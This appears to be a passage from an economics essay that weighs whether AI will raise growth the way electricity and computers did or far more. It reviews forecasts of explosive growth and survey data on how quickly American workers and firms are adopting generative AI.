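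Andrew McAfee, a researcher at MIT, gives more direct reasons to expect economic benefits early. In *Generally Faster* (McAfee, 2024), which he wrote as a visiting fellow at Google, he predicts that people will start to feel generative AI's transformative effects this decade. Electricity needed new transmission networks, but anyone with an internet connection can use a new AI model as soon as its developer releases it. People can give it instructions in ordinary language. Modern software also comes in standard parts that fit together, so developers can add AI to existing programs quickly.

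These are real advantages, and electricity's history offers some support. Factories' main gains came soon after utilities began to sell cheap power. But by then engineers had long known how to design a good electric factory. Firms adopting AI already have the network to deliver it, but they still have to work out how to organize their work around it.

McAfee concedes that the greatest benefits will come from redesigning whole organisations. He expects this redesign to be quick by historical standards, but experience with earlier software gives reasons to doubt it. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, firms that install large business-planning systems almost always spend several times as much on redesign and training as on the hardware and software. If the ratio is four to one, making the hardware and software free would cut the total cost by only a fifth.

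Online shopping is a closer parallel, because shops could reach customers over a network that already existed. It made up 0.2 percent of American retail sales in 1999 and was still only approaching 10 percent almost two decades later. Retailers had to build warehouses and delivery systems, and customers had to change their habits. Over that period, warehouse stores and supercentres changed retailing more than the internet did.

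Because AI is delivered over existing networks, firms therefore avoid much of the wait for new equipment, but they still need to make complementary investments. McAfee also expected cheap, easy access to help small firms catch up with large ones, but Baily and colleagues report that large firms appear to use AI far more than small ones.

Unlike earlier software, AI can do some of the complementary work itself. An electric motor could not draw up plans for a new factory, but AI agents can already change and test computer code with little supervision, which should make it cheaper to connect old systems. Employees can also learn to use a model by asking it questions. Managers would still have to decide who does what and persuade staff to accept it. AI's ability to do some of this work seems a better reason than the trend in past lags to expect a shorter delay, although it is too early to say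 how much time it will save.

### What the view predicts

McAfee cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI will add 0.4 percentage points a year to American GDP growth over the following decade. The Baily and colleagues working paper cites a later forecast from the same bank, that AI will eventually raise American labour productivity by 15 percent. How much that adds to yearly growth depends on how long it takes:

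- over 10 years, about 1.4 points a year
- over 20 years, about 0.7 points
- over 30 years, about 0.5 points

A reasonable summary of the middle view is that AI will add 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points to annual growth, starting by the early 2030s and continuing for more than a decade. Many forecasts based on the earlier pattern fall in the same range, so growth over the next ten years may not be enough to tell which view is right. The difference would show later, because an extra 0.7 points a year makes the economy 15 percent larger after twenty years and 42 percent larger if it lasts for fifty. An earlier start brings the gains forward but does not by itself increase their eventual size.

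This view is also compatible with a temporary slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that American productivity growth slowed between 1924 and 1932, then rose to 2.7 percent a year from 1933 to 1940. They take this as a sign that a general-purpose technology can bring several waves of growth, though recovery from the Depression may explain part of the second wave.

People who hold the middle view should move towards the more modest one if scientists use AI heavily for years without producing more useful discoveries for the same money, or if firms take as long to reorganise around AI as they did around computers.

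Evidence that AI can replace people across most of the economy would lead proponents of this view to expect larger effects. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, expects the gradual effects typical of general-purpose technologies but thinks AI could become more revolutionary if it eventually replaces humans. Kishtainy doubts that growth will become unlimited, because much of the economy is physical and AI would have to learn to poach eggs, cut hair and calm crying toddlers. Cheap, capable robots would weaken that objection. So would AI research that made the next generation of AI much easier to build, since the gains from better research could then grow instead of staying at a few tenths of a point.

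## The view that AI does not belong in the class

Some researchers think earlier technologies are a poor guide to AI's effects because steam engines, electric motors and computers all needed people to work with them, and AI will not. The best-known versions of this argument come from Tom Davidson and Holden Karnofsky, both then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, and from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI. The two pairs' judgements are not fully independent, since Open Philanthropy also supported Erdil and Besiroglu's work. Only some of the argument's five premises describe AI as it is now.

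| Premise | Does it hold for today's AI? |
| --- | --- |
| Earlier general-purpose technologies left people as the indispensable input | This is a claim about history |
| AI can do most of what workers do, and developers can copy it | Copying yes, most work not yet |
| AI can do the research that improves AI and other technologies | In part |
| AI can help to install itself | In part, mostly in software |
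| Growth could far exceed anything in the class | This is a forecast |

### Why people were the limit

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) starts from the long history of growth. For thousands of years, extra output fed more people, some of whom had ideas that raised output again, so growth sped up. This feedback loop ended around 1880 in the richest countries. Families had fewer children as incomes rose, and extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. Since 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown by a fairly steady 2 percent a year.

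Electricity and computers spread after that change. They raised what each worker could produce, but no country could use the proceeds to manufacture more workers. Steam fits the account less well because it spread in Britain while the population was still growing along with output, though even then a new worker took many years to raise.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, accept that past technologies are a good guide to most new ones. Computers, electricity, cars and aeroplanes did not noticeably lift growth above its 2 percent trend, and they would expect fusion power not to either. They make an exception for AI that can replace workers because labour is the one major input that investment cannot expand. Whether expanding it would remove the limit on growth depends on which other inputs would then run short.

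This is the best supported of the five premises, but other explanations for the steady growth of the last century remain possible. Davidson assigns a probability of about 75 percent to the view that population growth ultimately drove it. He also considers whether growth stopped accelerating because useful ideas became much harder to find. If that was the main reason, a vast new workforce would do less to speed up growth.

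### Workers that developers can copy

AI developers can already train a model once and then run as many copies as their computers allow. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that developers can also choose the best model to copy, whereas a company can't duplicate its best engineer.

They estimated in 2023 that enough computing to match one human brain would cost about $15,000. But the brain may need ten times as much computing as they assumed, and they left out the cost of robots. They also calculated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million AI workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. Even perfect software would therefore have needed more chips to match that labour force. However, the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, a rate that would cut it to a tenth in a little over eight years.

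The other half of the premise, that AI can do most of what workers do, is about future systems. The tasks people used Claude for in late 2025 made up roughly 11 percent of paid work, and much of the rest is physical. Models have since become able to do much longer tasks, which supports the premise for office work but not yet for plumbing or nursing.

Forecasts differ widely on when AI will be able to do most or all human work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that some leaders of AI companies expect systems able to do most economically valuable work within one to four years. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median was 2060 in the same survey a year earlier, so the 2047 figure may itself be out of date.

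### Research by AI

In the microscope comparison, AI makes human researchers somewhat more productive, and growth rises by a few tenths of a percentage point. Davidson describes a stronger effect if AI could replace researchers. Extra output would fund more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output again. This would restore the feedback loop that ran before 1880, without the wait for children to grow up.

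Karnofsky's case in *Forecasting transformative AI* centres on this. He focuses on AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. In August 2021 he put the chance of such AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

Today's AI only partly fits this description, because it is still much weaker at open-ended research than at problems whose answers are easy to check. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching the share of AI research that AI carries out for evidence of a larger change. If that share passes 50 percent, they think forecasters who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions.

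But automating research does not guarantee faster growth. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) lists four possible results of automating AI development: runaway improvement, a steeper trend, a one-time boost, or just enough help to keep the present trend going. The outcome depends largely on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### Whether AI can install itself

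The long delays for electricity and computers came largely from reorganisation, so the argument for rapid growth depends on AI shortening that stage too. Its advocates have written little about this. Davidson includes "the implementation of new technologies" in a list of things AI would have to speed up to cause explosive growth, so it is more a condition of his forecast than a finding. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that delays of a few years in building up the stock of AI workers would lower growth only slightly. They also note that China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year. Explosive growth would be roughly double the 15 percent that economies have reached in single years, and AI could help with the building work.

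The premise that firms can adopt AI without first reorganising seems strongest for AI that can do a whole job. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings around the electric motor because it replaced only the steam engine, and the workers' tasks still had to be reorganised. An AI that could do everything an accounts clerk does could use the clerk's software, answer the same emails and report to the same manager. The firm might still reorganise later to gain more.

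Today's AI rarely does a whole job on its own. It can write the software that connects one system to another, but someone usually has to decide which parts of a job to hand over and then check the results. The American factories that adopted earlier forms of AI lost output at first, but those systems were much narrower, so the factories' experience is weak evidence of what an AI that could do a whole job would do to output.

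AI researchers seem to expect a long delay between AI being able to do all work and AI actually doing it. In the survey that gave 2047 for machines better than people at every task, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues warn that wording alone can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years, but this gap is 69 years. If AI could largely install itself, the two dates should be much closer.

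### The growth rates people forecast

The usual threshold for explosive growth is 30 percent a year, about ten times the world economy's recent growth rate. According to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), the world economy now doubles every 20 to 30 years, and at 30 percent it would double every two to three. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects several forecasts from people in the AI industry, which the table lists beside the researchers' forecasts.

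| Forecaster | Date | Yearly growth | Odds or conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson | June 2021 | Over 30% by 2100 | More than 10% likely, or more than one-third if AI can replace workers |
| Karnofsky | August 2021 | Possibly 100% or more | If AI automates science and technology |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | September 2023 | Over 30% by 2100 | About even, if AI automates nearly all work |
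| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | 2024 | 30% and beyond | Possible in the decade ahead |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | – | 10 to 15% | Possible with AI |
| Sholto Douglas, researcher at Anthropic | – | "Economic doublings" | In the 2030s |

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed Douglas's forecast. OODA Loop takes it to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but the phrase is ambiguous, since two doublings over the decade would need only about 15 percent a year, close to Amodei's figure. People who work at AI companies know better than outsiders what their systems can do, but they also benefit when investors have high expectations. The researchers' forecasts are more useful because the researchers explain their reasoning and assign probabilities to it.

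Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to the idea that AI will cause explosive growth, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and people's preference for dealing with other people. They judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent such growth by itself. They still put the odds of explosive growth at only about even, partly because they apply growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

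A wider group of experts was much more sceptical. In a survey that Davidson discusses, every respondent thought it 90 percent likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But they did not specialise in such long-range forecasts, and on average they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. The organisers had shown them only twentieth-century growth data and had not asked about advanced AI, so the respondents may not have considered this possibility.

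Economic growth could also rise sharply well before AI automates every task. In a model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year at around 50 to 70 percent of tasks. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does a similar share of tasks by 2030, yet GDP is only 32 percent higher after six years. The two models therefore differ in how much extra output the economy gets when AI takes over a task.

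Growth could stay modest for some time and still become explosive this century. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises a recent article by the economist Charles Jones, whose growth models Davidson draws on. Jones expects AI's capabilities to keep growing very rapidly but to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. Davidson wrote in 2021 that economic trends pointed against explosive growth in the next twenty years. Their views on the 2030s are fairly similar. Both disagree with Aschenbrenner and, on most readings, with Douglas.

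Davidson was cautious partly because no part of the economy was growing explosively, but that may have changed. The newsletter Import AI reports an estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing by about 2,600 percent a year after adjustment for quality. But the sector was still less than 1 percent of the American economy, and the adjustment counts better and cheaper AI as more output, so the growth rate may overstate the increase in value to customers.

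### Farming and industry as the comparison

Supporters of this view find precedents for AI in the shifts to farming and to industry, after which the economic growth rate rose many times over. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu calls acceleration on this scale "something of a historical norm". By the estimates Davidson uses, annual growth of the world economy first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Someone in 1400 who ruled out 3 percent growth as unprecedented would have been wrong, and Davidson thinks the same could be true of someone who rules out 30 percent today.

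The strength of this argument depends on measuring the rises in growth as multiples. Growth has never risen by more than about three percentage points, and reaching 30 percent would take another 27.

The economist Robin Hanson developed the comparison furthest. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides economic history into periods, each with its own steady growth rate. These are the estimates from his preferred model.

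| Mode | Time for the economy to double | When it began to dominate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Farming doubled the economy about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Under industry, the economy doubles every 6.3 years. If a new mode of growth brought a jump as large as the one from farming to industry, the economy would double about every 2.3 weeks (6.3 years ÷ 144). With a jump as large as the one from hunting to farming, it would double about every 1.3 weeks.

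These figures are much less certain than they look. Another of Hanson's models fits the same history about as well, and it gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. Under his preferred model, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996 if industry had lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting. If industry only began to dominate in 2020, world growth should by then have been 5 to 6 percent a year and rising, but it has stayed at around 3 percent. In Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson keeps his basic forecast that the economy will double every month or faster within a century or so.

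He also observes that a new mode would start as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy. The AI sector now looks like that, but he adds that such sectors have almost always slowed once the size of the surrounding economy limited their growth.

### How good the ancient data are

Nobody measured economic output in 5000 BC, so economists infer it from population estimates. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) calls most of the figures before modern times "extremely unreliable". He traced one influential series for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this continued a longer acceleration, since a one-time increase in growth would fit the data at least as well.

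A smooth acceleration in growth is easy to extend into the future. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to the whole history of growth, and it gives 2043 as the most likely first year of explosive growth. Such curves have a poor record. According to Open Philanthropy, in 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues, not entirely seriously, extended a similar curve for population and reached infinity in 2026, but birth rates fell long before then. Davidson does not trust these curves unless AI comes to replace workers and so restores the loop between output and people.

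In a reply to Garfinkel, Roodman grants that the data are very bad and that growth may have risen in separate bursts. The economy in 1820 was somewhat larger than his own model, fitted to data up to 1700, would have predicted. But he notes that if growth came in bursts in the past, another burst is still possible. Karnofsky argues similarly in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, conceding that separate bursts would make his case somewhat weaker.

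Other evidence for the loop does not depend on ancient growth rates. Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BC. Ranked from highest to lowest, the regions' initial populations matched their levels of technology in 1500 exactly. The chance of a random match is 1 in 120. But Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain both its large population and its technology.

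Garfinkel's criticism seems to show that the historical growth curve can't be used to predict when a growth explosion would happen. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that replacing workers would change how growth works, because that claim comes from growth theory and the record since 1880.

### The scale of electricity or the scale of industry

People who call AI "transformative" often mean different amounts of change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, propose three levels of practically irreversible change, which differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

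- **Narrowly transformative AI** would change one domain for good, as nuclear weapons changed war. They think wider use of existing surveillance tools or autonomous weapons could do this.
- **Transformative AI** would change most important parts of life and raise productivity across the economy, as electricity did. Their examples of possible routes include computers that people can instruct in ordinary language.
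- **Radically transformative AI** would change measures of human welfare as much as the shifts to farming and industry did. They expect this mainly from systems that can do the majority of economically relevant tasks.

On this scheme, electricity could be the right comparison for today's AI, and the industrial revolution could be the right comparison for a later kind of AI. Computers that take instructions in ordinary language are now common, while AI that can do most jobs is still a forecast. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also think AI could reach electricity's level of impact much faster than electricity did, because AI can be added to existing information technology.

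They acknowledge that the comparison with industry has a weakness, because no single technology has clearly caused a change of that size. Even steam, the obvious candidate, added almost nothing to British growth before 1830. They suggest that AI may be less like one invention than like a method that produces a cluster of them, which is close to what Crafts meant by the method of invention.

They leave open whether AI would have to pass through the level of electricity before reaching the level of industry. If it doesn't have to, AI could spread through offices and factories at an ordinary pace for years and still cause a much larger change once it could replace most workers.

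## Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did

If AI follows the earlier pattern, it should take decades to become a large part of most people's work, but it should get there sooner if it can spread over computers and networks that firms already have. Surveys from its first few years show that generative AI has reached American workers at about the pace of the internet and roughly two to three times the pace of the personal computer, though it still helps with only about 6 percent of their working hours.

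### What an adoption curve measures

Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly, while a technology is expensive and unfamiliar. It speeds up as prices fall and people copy one another, and it levels off once most of those who would benefit are using it. A common formula for this is the logistic curve:

share using it in year t = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−speed × (t − midpoint)))

The ceiling is the share that eventually uses the technology, and the midpoint is the year in which adoption gets halfway there.

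It is hard to estimate a technology's ceiling from early adoption figures. Suppose two technologies both have a speed of 0.7, but one has a ceiling of 50 percent and a midpoint in year 5, while the other has a ceiling of 90 percent and a midpoint in year 6. About 10 percent of people use each of them in year 3, but by year 10 the shares are 49 and 85 percent.

The figures also depend on what counts as use. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham 2026) reports a technology trade association's finding that 75 percent of American adults have tried generative AI. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask more detailed questions in a quarterly survey of about 5,000 working-age adults. The table lists Wham's figure above their figures for the second quarter of 2026, which come from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and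 colleagues 2026) and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| Measure of generative AI use in the United States | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Adults who have ever used it | 75% |
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use it for any purpose | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39% |
| Working hours in which people use it | 6.3% |
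| Working hours it saves, by workers' own estimates | 2.2% |

The last two rows matter most for economic growth, but only the third can be compared with a long historical record. Bick and his co-authors modelled their question about use at work on one the American government asked about computers between 1984 and 2003. They regard their figures as a lower bound because people may not notice AI built into other software.

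### Arrival and depth

The broadest evidence on earlier technologies comes from comparisons between countries. Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, and the delay was shorter for newer technologies. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

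The 47-year average includes countries that adopted very late, so it is not a forecast for the United States. It also measures the time until a country starts using a technology, whereas Crafts's lags of 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity run until productivity rises. Fifteen technologies are better evidence of a trend than Crafts's two lags, but the trend is only in how soon countries start using them.

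Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they used them. A 2022 version of the paper covers 25 technologies and describes each country's adoption with the same basic curve. A later arrival moves the curve sideways, and lighter use lowers it.

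AI seems to fit this pattern. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) examined use of Anthropic's Claude models in more than 150 countries. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of the working-age population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. These figures cover only one company's product, but they show that AI can arrive in many countries almost at once and still be used very unevenly.

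### Four technologies on one clock

Comparing how fast AI and earlier technologies spread requires a start date for each. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) count from the first usable product. They date this to 1896 for electricity, when a transmission line from Niagara Falls reached Buffalo, to 1977 for the personal computer, and to 1995 for the commercial internet. For generative AI, they choose GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019.

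| Technology | Share of American workers using it, with years since the first product |
| --- | --- |
| Personal computer | 25% (7 years), 37% (12), 46% (16), 56% (26) |
| Internet | 16% (2 years), 26% (5), 42% (6), 42% (8) |
| Generative AI | 33% (5.5 years), 45% (7) |

By this measure, AI has spread about as fast as the internet did and much faster than the computer. Home use gives a similar result. Between 39 and 45 percent of adults were using generative AI in years five and six. A similar share of households had internet access in year five, but computers took 22 years to reach that share and electricity took 26.

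GPT-2 is a debatable starting point because it mainly interested researchers, and few workers could have used it for their jobs. Most people could first practically use a language model when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Esposito and Zhang treat ChatGPT as the counterpart of the 1981 IBM PC, which made the personal computer a mass-market standard. The table shows how long each technology took to reach 42 to 46 percent of workers, counting from different starting points, including the scientific or technical breakthroughs that Esposito and Zhang identify.

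| Clock starts at | Generative AI | Internet | Personal computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The breakthrough | 13.5 years (AlexNet, an image-recognition system, 2012) | – | 22 years (microprocessor, 1971) |
| The first usable product | 7 years (GPT-2, 2019) | 6 years (1995) | 16 years (1977) |
| The mass-market product | 3.5 years (ChatGPT, 2022) | 6 years (1995) | 12 years (IBM PC, 1981) |

AI has spread 1.6 to 3.4 times as fast as the personal computer, depending on the starting point. It also spread faster than the internet if measured from ChatGPT's release, taking a little over half as long, but it took slightly longer than the internet if measured from GPT-2's release.

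In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming counted from each technology's mass-market launch and concluded in 2024 that AI was spreading faster than the personal computer and the internet had. ChatGPT seems the better starting point for measuring how quickly people take up a product once they can get it, while GPT-2 is better for measuring how long a technology takes to get from the laboratory to the workplace. By that second measure, progress has not sped up lately, since Esposito and Zhang count six years from breakthrough to first product for both computers and AI, compared with fourteen for electricity.

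The dispute over starting dates disappears if the comparison uses the yearly gain once a technology is spreading:

- **Generative AI:** from 33.3 to 45.2 percent of workers between August 2024 and May 2026, or 6.8 percentage points a year
- **Internet:** from 16 to 42 percent between 1997 and 2001, or 6.5 points a year
- **Personal computer:** from 25 to 46 percent between 1984 and 1993, or 2.3 points a year

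By this measure, AI has spread as fast as the internet and nearly three times as fast as the computer. This seems the fairest of the comparisons, although it covers less than two years of AI's spread.

Newer data make this result less certain. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the survey by Bick and his co-authors, puts adoption at 40.5 percent of workers in August 2026, nearly five points below the earlier figure. AI's share of working hours fell from 6.3 to 5.3 percent. Each survey includes about 3,500 workers, so chance alone would rarely produce such a large fall in adoption. But the same page gives a figure of about 44 percent for adoption at work when it compares AI with computers, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. If 40.5 percent is right, AI adoption has grown by 3.6 points a year since August 2024, about half the internet's pace but still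 faster than the computer's.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports conflicting results from other surveys of use at work, with one showing a decline and Gallup's showing continued growth. Internet adoption at work stalled at 42 percent from 2001 to 2003, and the earlier digital technologies that Arnon compared slowed at a similar level, so a pause in AI adoption at this level would not be unusual.

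The same percentage of users also implied more commitment for computers than it does for AI. An employer in 1984 had to buy an expensive computer for each desk and would normally expect the worker to use it often, whereas a worker today can try a chatbot for free and count as a user after a few questions. Fortune (2026) reports that in a Gallup poll from autumn 2025, nearly half of workers used AI at least a few times a year, but only 12 percent used it daily.

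### How many firms use AI

The Census Bureau surveys American businesses with employees every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. Esposito and Zhang report that the share rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent in October 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to "any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing or accounts, and the share jumped to 17 percent. By October 2026 it had reached 24 percent.

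The change of wording thus raised the figure about as much in one month as growth did in the next eleven. Joining the two series into one line would show a surge that did not happen. The next figures may be even harder to compare, because since 19 October 2026 the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that it was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). An executive order required the new term.

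Willison also shows why a short dip in adoption can mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data that appeared to show AI use falling among large firms. On the broader question, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 41 percent in October, compared with 23 percent that month among firms with one to four employees.

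The overall Census figure counts every firm equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. That share is still below the 41 percent of workers who told Bick and his co-authors in November 2025 that they used generative AI for their jobs. Some workers probably use it without the knowledge of the person who answers the Census survey for their firm.

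Other sources give much higher figures for firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census data with payments recorded by Ramp, a company that manages business spending, and with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in four countries.

| Source | Firms using AI | Who and what counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
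| Census Bureau, October 2026 | 24% | American businesses with employees; any use in two weeks |
| Ramp, September 2026 | 56% | American businesses in Ramp's own data; any payment for AI in a month |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | Firms of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia; active use |
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Organisations of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries; regular use in at least one function |

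The Census figure is the best guide to American firms in general. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp figure as covering more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample. McKinsey's respondents work disproportionately for large organisations, and 36 percent are at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The Ramp and McKinsey figures are better evidence about early adopters than about the whole economy.

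### How much work AI does

A payment to an AI company could be for one subscription or for a system that handles every customer call. The evidence mostly suggests light use. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. More than two-thirds of the executives in the Yotzov survey used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

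If the 45.2 percent of American workers who use AI for their jobs account for the 6.3 percent of work hours that involve AI, they use it for an average of about 14 percent of their time, or roughly five and a half hours in a 40-hour week. They estimate that it saves them about two hours a week.

AI's share of working hours grew from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 6.3 percent in mid-2026, and nearly all of that growth seems to come from more workers using it. The share of workers using AI for their jobs rose from 31.0 to 45.2 percent over the same period, an increase of 46 percent, compared with 54 percent for AI's share of hours. Bick and colleagues also found that weekly hours of AI use at work were flat per user. FRED Blog infers from the rise in hours that existing users are relying on AI more heavily. That could still be true of experienced users, because newcomers tend to start with a few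 tasks and so lower the average.

Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". They asked workers which of their main tasks they used AI for. The share of workers using it was above 20 percent in about four out of five occupations, but above 70 percent in only about one in six. The highest rate for any task was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. Several tasks, including driving trucks and collecting samples from patients, had no reported use.

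Electricity offers a rough comparison for how much work is done with AI. Esposito and Zhang report that electric motors supplied a tenth of American factory power eight years after the Niagara line opened. Seven years after GPT-2, people were using AI in 6.3 percent of working hours. Factory power and working hours are different measures, and motors drove machines entirely while AI only assists workers. Even so, AI's large lead in number of users does not obviously extend to the amount of work done with it.

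### Quick access and slow reorganisation

The fast spread of AI shows that costly equipment and power, which held back steam and electricity, are no longer much of an obstacle for users. Like McAfee, Appel and colleagues attribute this speed to existing digital equipment and ease of use, along with AI's usefulness. Price also does not seem to hold back businesses that already use AI. In Anthropic's data on companies that build Claude into their own software, the most common tasks tended to cost more than rare ones.

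The reason use remains light is less obvious. AI may not yet be good enough at the remaining work, and this must be part of the explanation for nurses and lorry drivers. But Bick and colleagues found large differences in AI use between people doing the same task, and the limits of the technology can't easily explain why one analyst uses AI to prepare a report and another does not.

The way employers organise work probably explains some of the difference. Clerical and administrative staff use AI less than one would expect from what it can do. Bick and colleagues suggest that compliance and data privacy rules, along with weaker technical skills, may hold them back. People in jobs with a lot of freedom to decide how they work use AI more than expected. This looks like the start of a process in which individuals adopt AI first and organisations follow.

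Individual workers could still come to use AI more without any reorganisation. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that people whose jobs include tasks well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. Once someone has learned to use AI, applying it to another task takes little extra effort. That could raise AI's share of working hours within a few years, though hours per user have so far stayed flat.

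Larger changes require work by the firm. Appel and colleagues found that complex uses depend on giving a model the right information about the business, which may mean expensive work to modernise scattered records. Complementary investments like these delayed the gains from computers. Esposito and Zhang also count the rise in American private AI investment, from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, as complementary investment. But much of that money probably pays for building AI rather than redesigning the work of the firms that buy it.

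The light use of AI supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adaptation is the slow stage. But part of electricity's 40-year lag was a wait for cheap power, and people have gained access to AI faster, which is a reason not to apply the full 40 years to AI.

### Whether AI can speed up the reorganisation

AI might shorten the remaining delay by doing some of the reorganising itself. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with suggesting that AI could work out how to use new technologies in unfamiliar settings, as skilled workers did in the past.

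The share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27 percent in late 2024 to 39 percent in August 2025. Among businesses using Claude through their own software, 77 percent of uses involved automation. But a business can hand over tasks without redesigning its departments, just as a factory owner could replace a steam engine with an electric motor without redesigning the factory.

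OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) compares typical firms among its customers with the heaviest-using tenth, which generate 8.3 times as much AI output per active user. The heavy users also make more use of features that connect agents to company information, tools and repeatable processes. Agents may have helped these firms reorganise, or well-organised firms may find agents easier to use. The gap between the two groups is widening, so whatever the heavy users have learned is not yet spreading quickly to typical firms. The data come from the company that sells these products, and the amount of text a model generates is only a rough measure of useful work.

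New firms can avoid much of this reorganisation. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found generative AI had raised the number of new firms by 10 to 20 percent in the industries where it helps founders most. In the computer era, new firms took a long time to change the economy. By 1998, firms that first hired workers in 1978 or later accounted for only 42 percent of American payroll jobs. AI could let new firms grow faster, but through early 2026 the industries most exposed to language models had created no more jobs at new establishments than similar industries.

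## Whether replacing labour removes the limit on growth

Americans still use AI in only about 6 percent of their working hours, mostly as an assistant. The case for explosive growth is instead about an economy in which AI does the work itself and investment can add workers as easily as machines. Economic theory gives a fairly clear answer on whether replacing all labour would remove the limit on growth. If AI replaces only some labour, the answer depends on how much the economy needs the remaining work.

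### Growth when capital does all the work

In an ordinary economy, investment alone can't keep growth going, because workers become scarce relative to machines. If capital earns 40 percent of income, then in the standard model, doubling the number of machines with the same workforce raises output by 32 percent (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32), so output per machine falls by about a third. Further investment adds less and less output, until it only replaces the machines that wear out.

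If machines can do all the work, doubling them doubles output. Let A be the yearly output of one unit of capital, s the fraction of output that people save and invest, and δ the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Then:

growth = s × A − δ

With 25 percent saving, 5 percent depreciation and an output of 0.4 per unit of capital, growth is:

0.25 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.05, or 5 percent a year

If better AI doubles output per unit of capital to 0.8, growth triples:

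0.25 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.15, or 15 percent a year

Nothing in the formula makes this growth slow down later. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue that such growth is very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but stress that standard growth theory does not rule it out.

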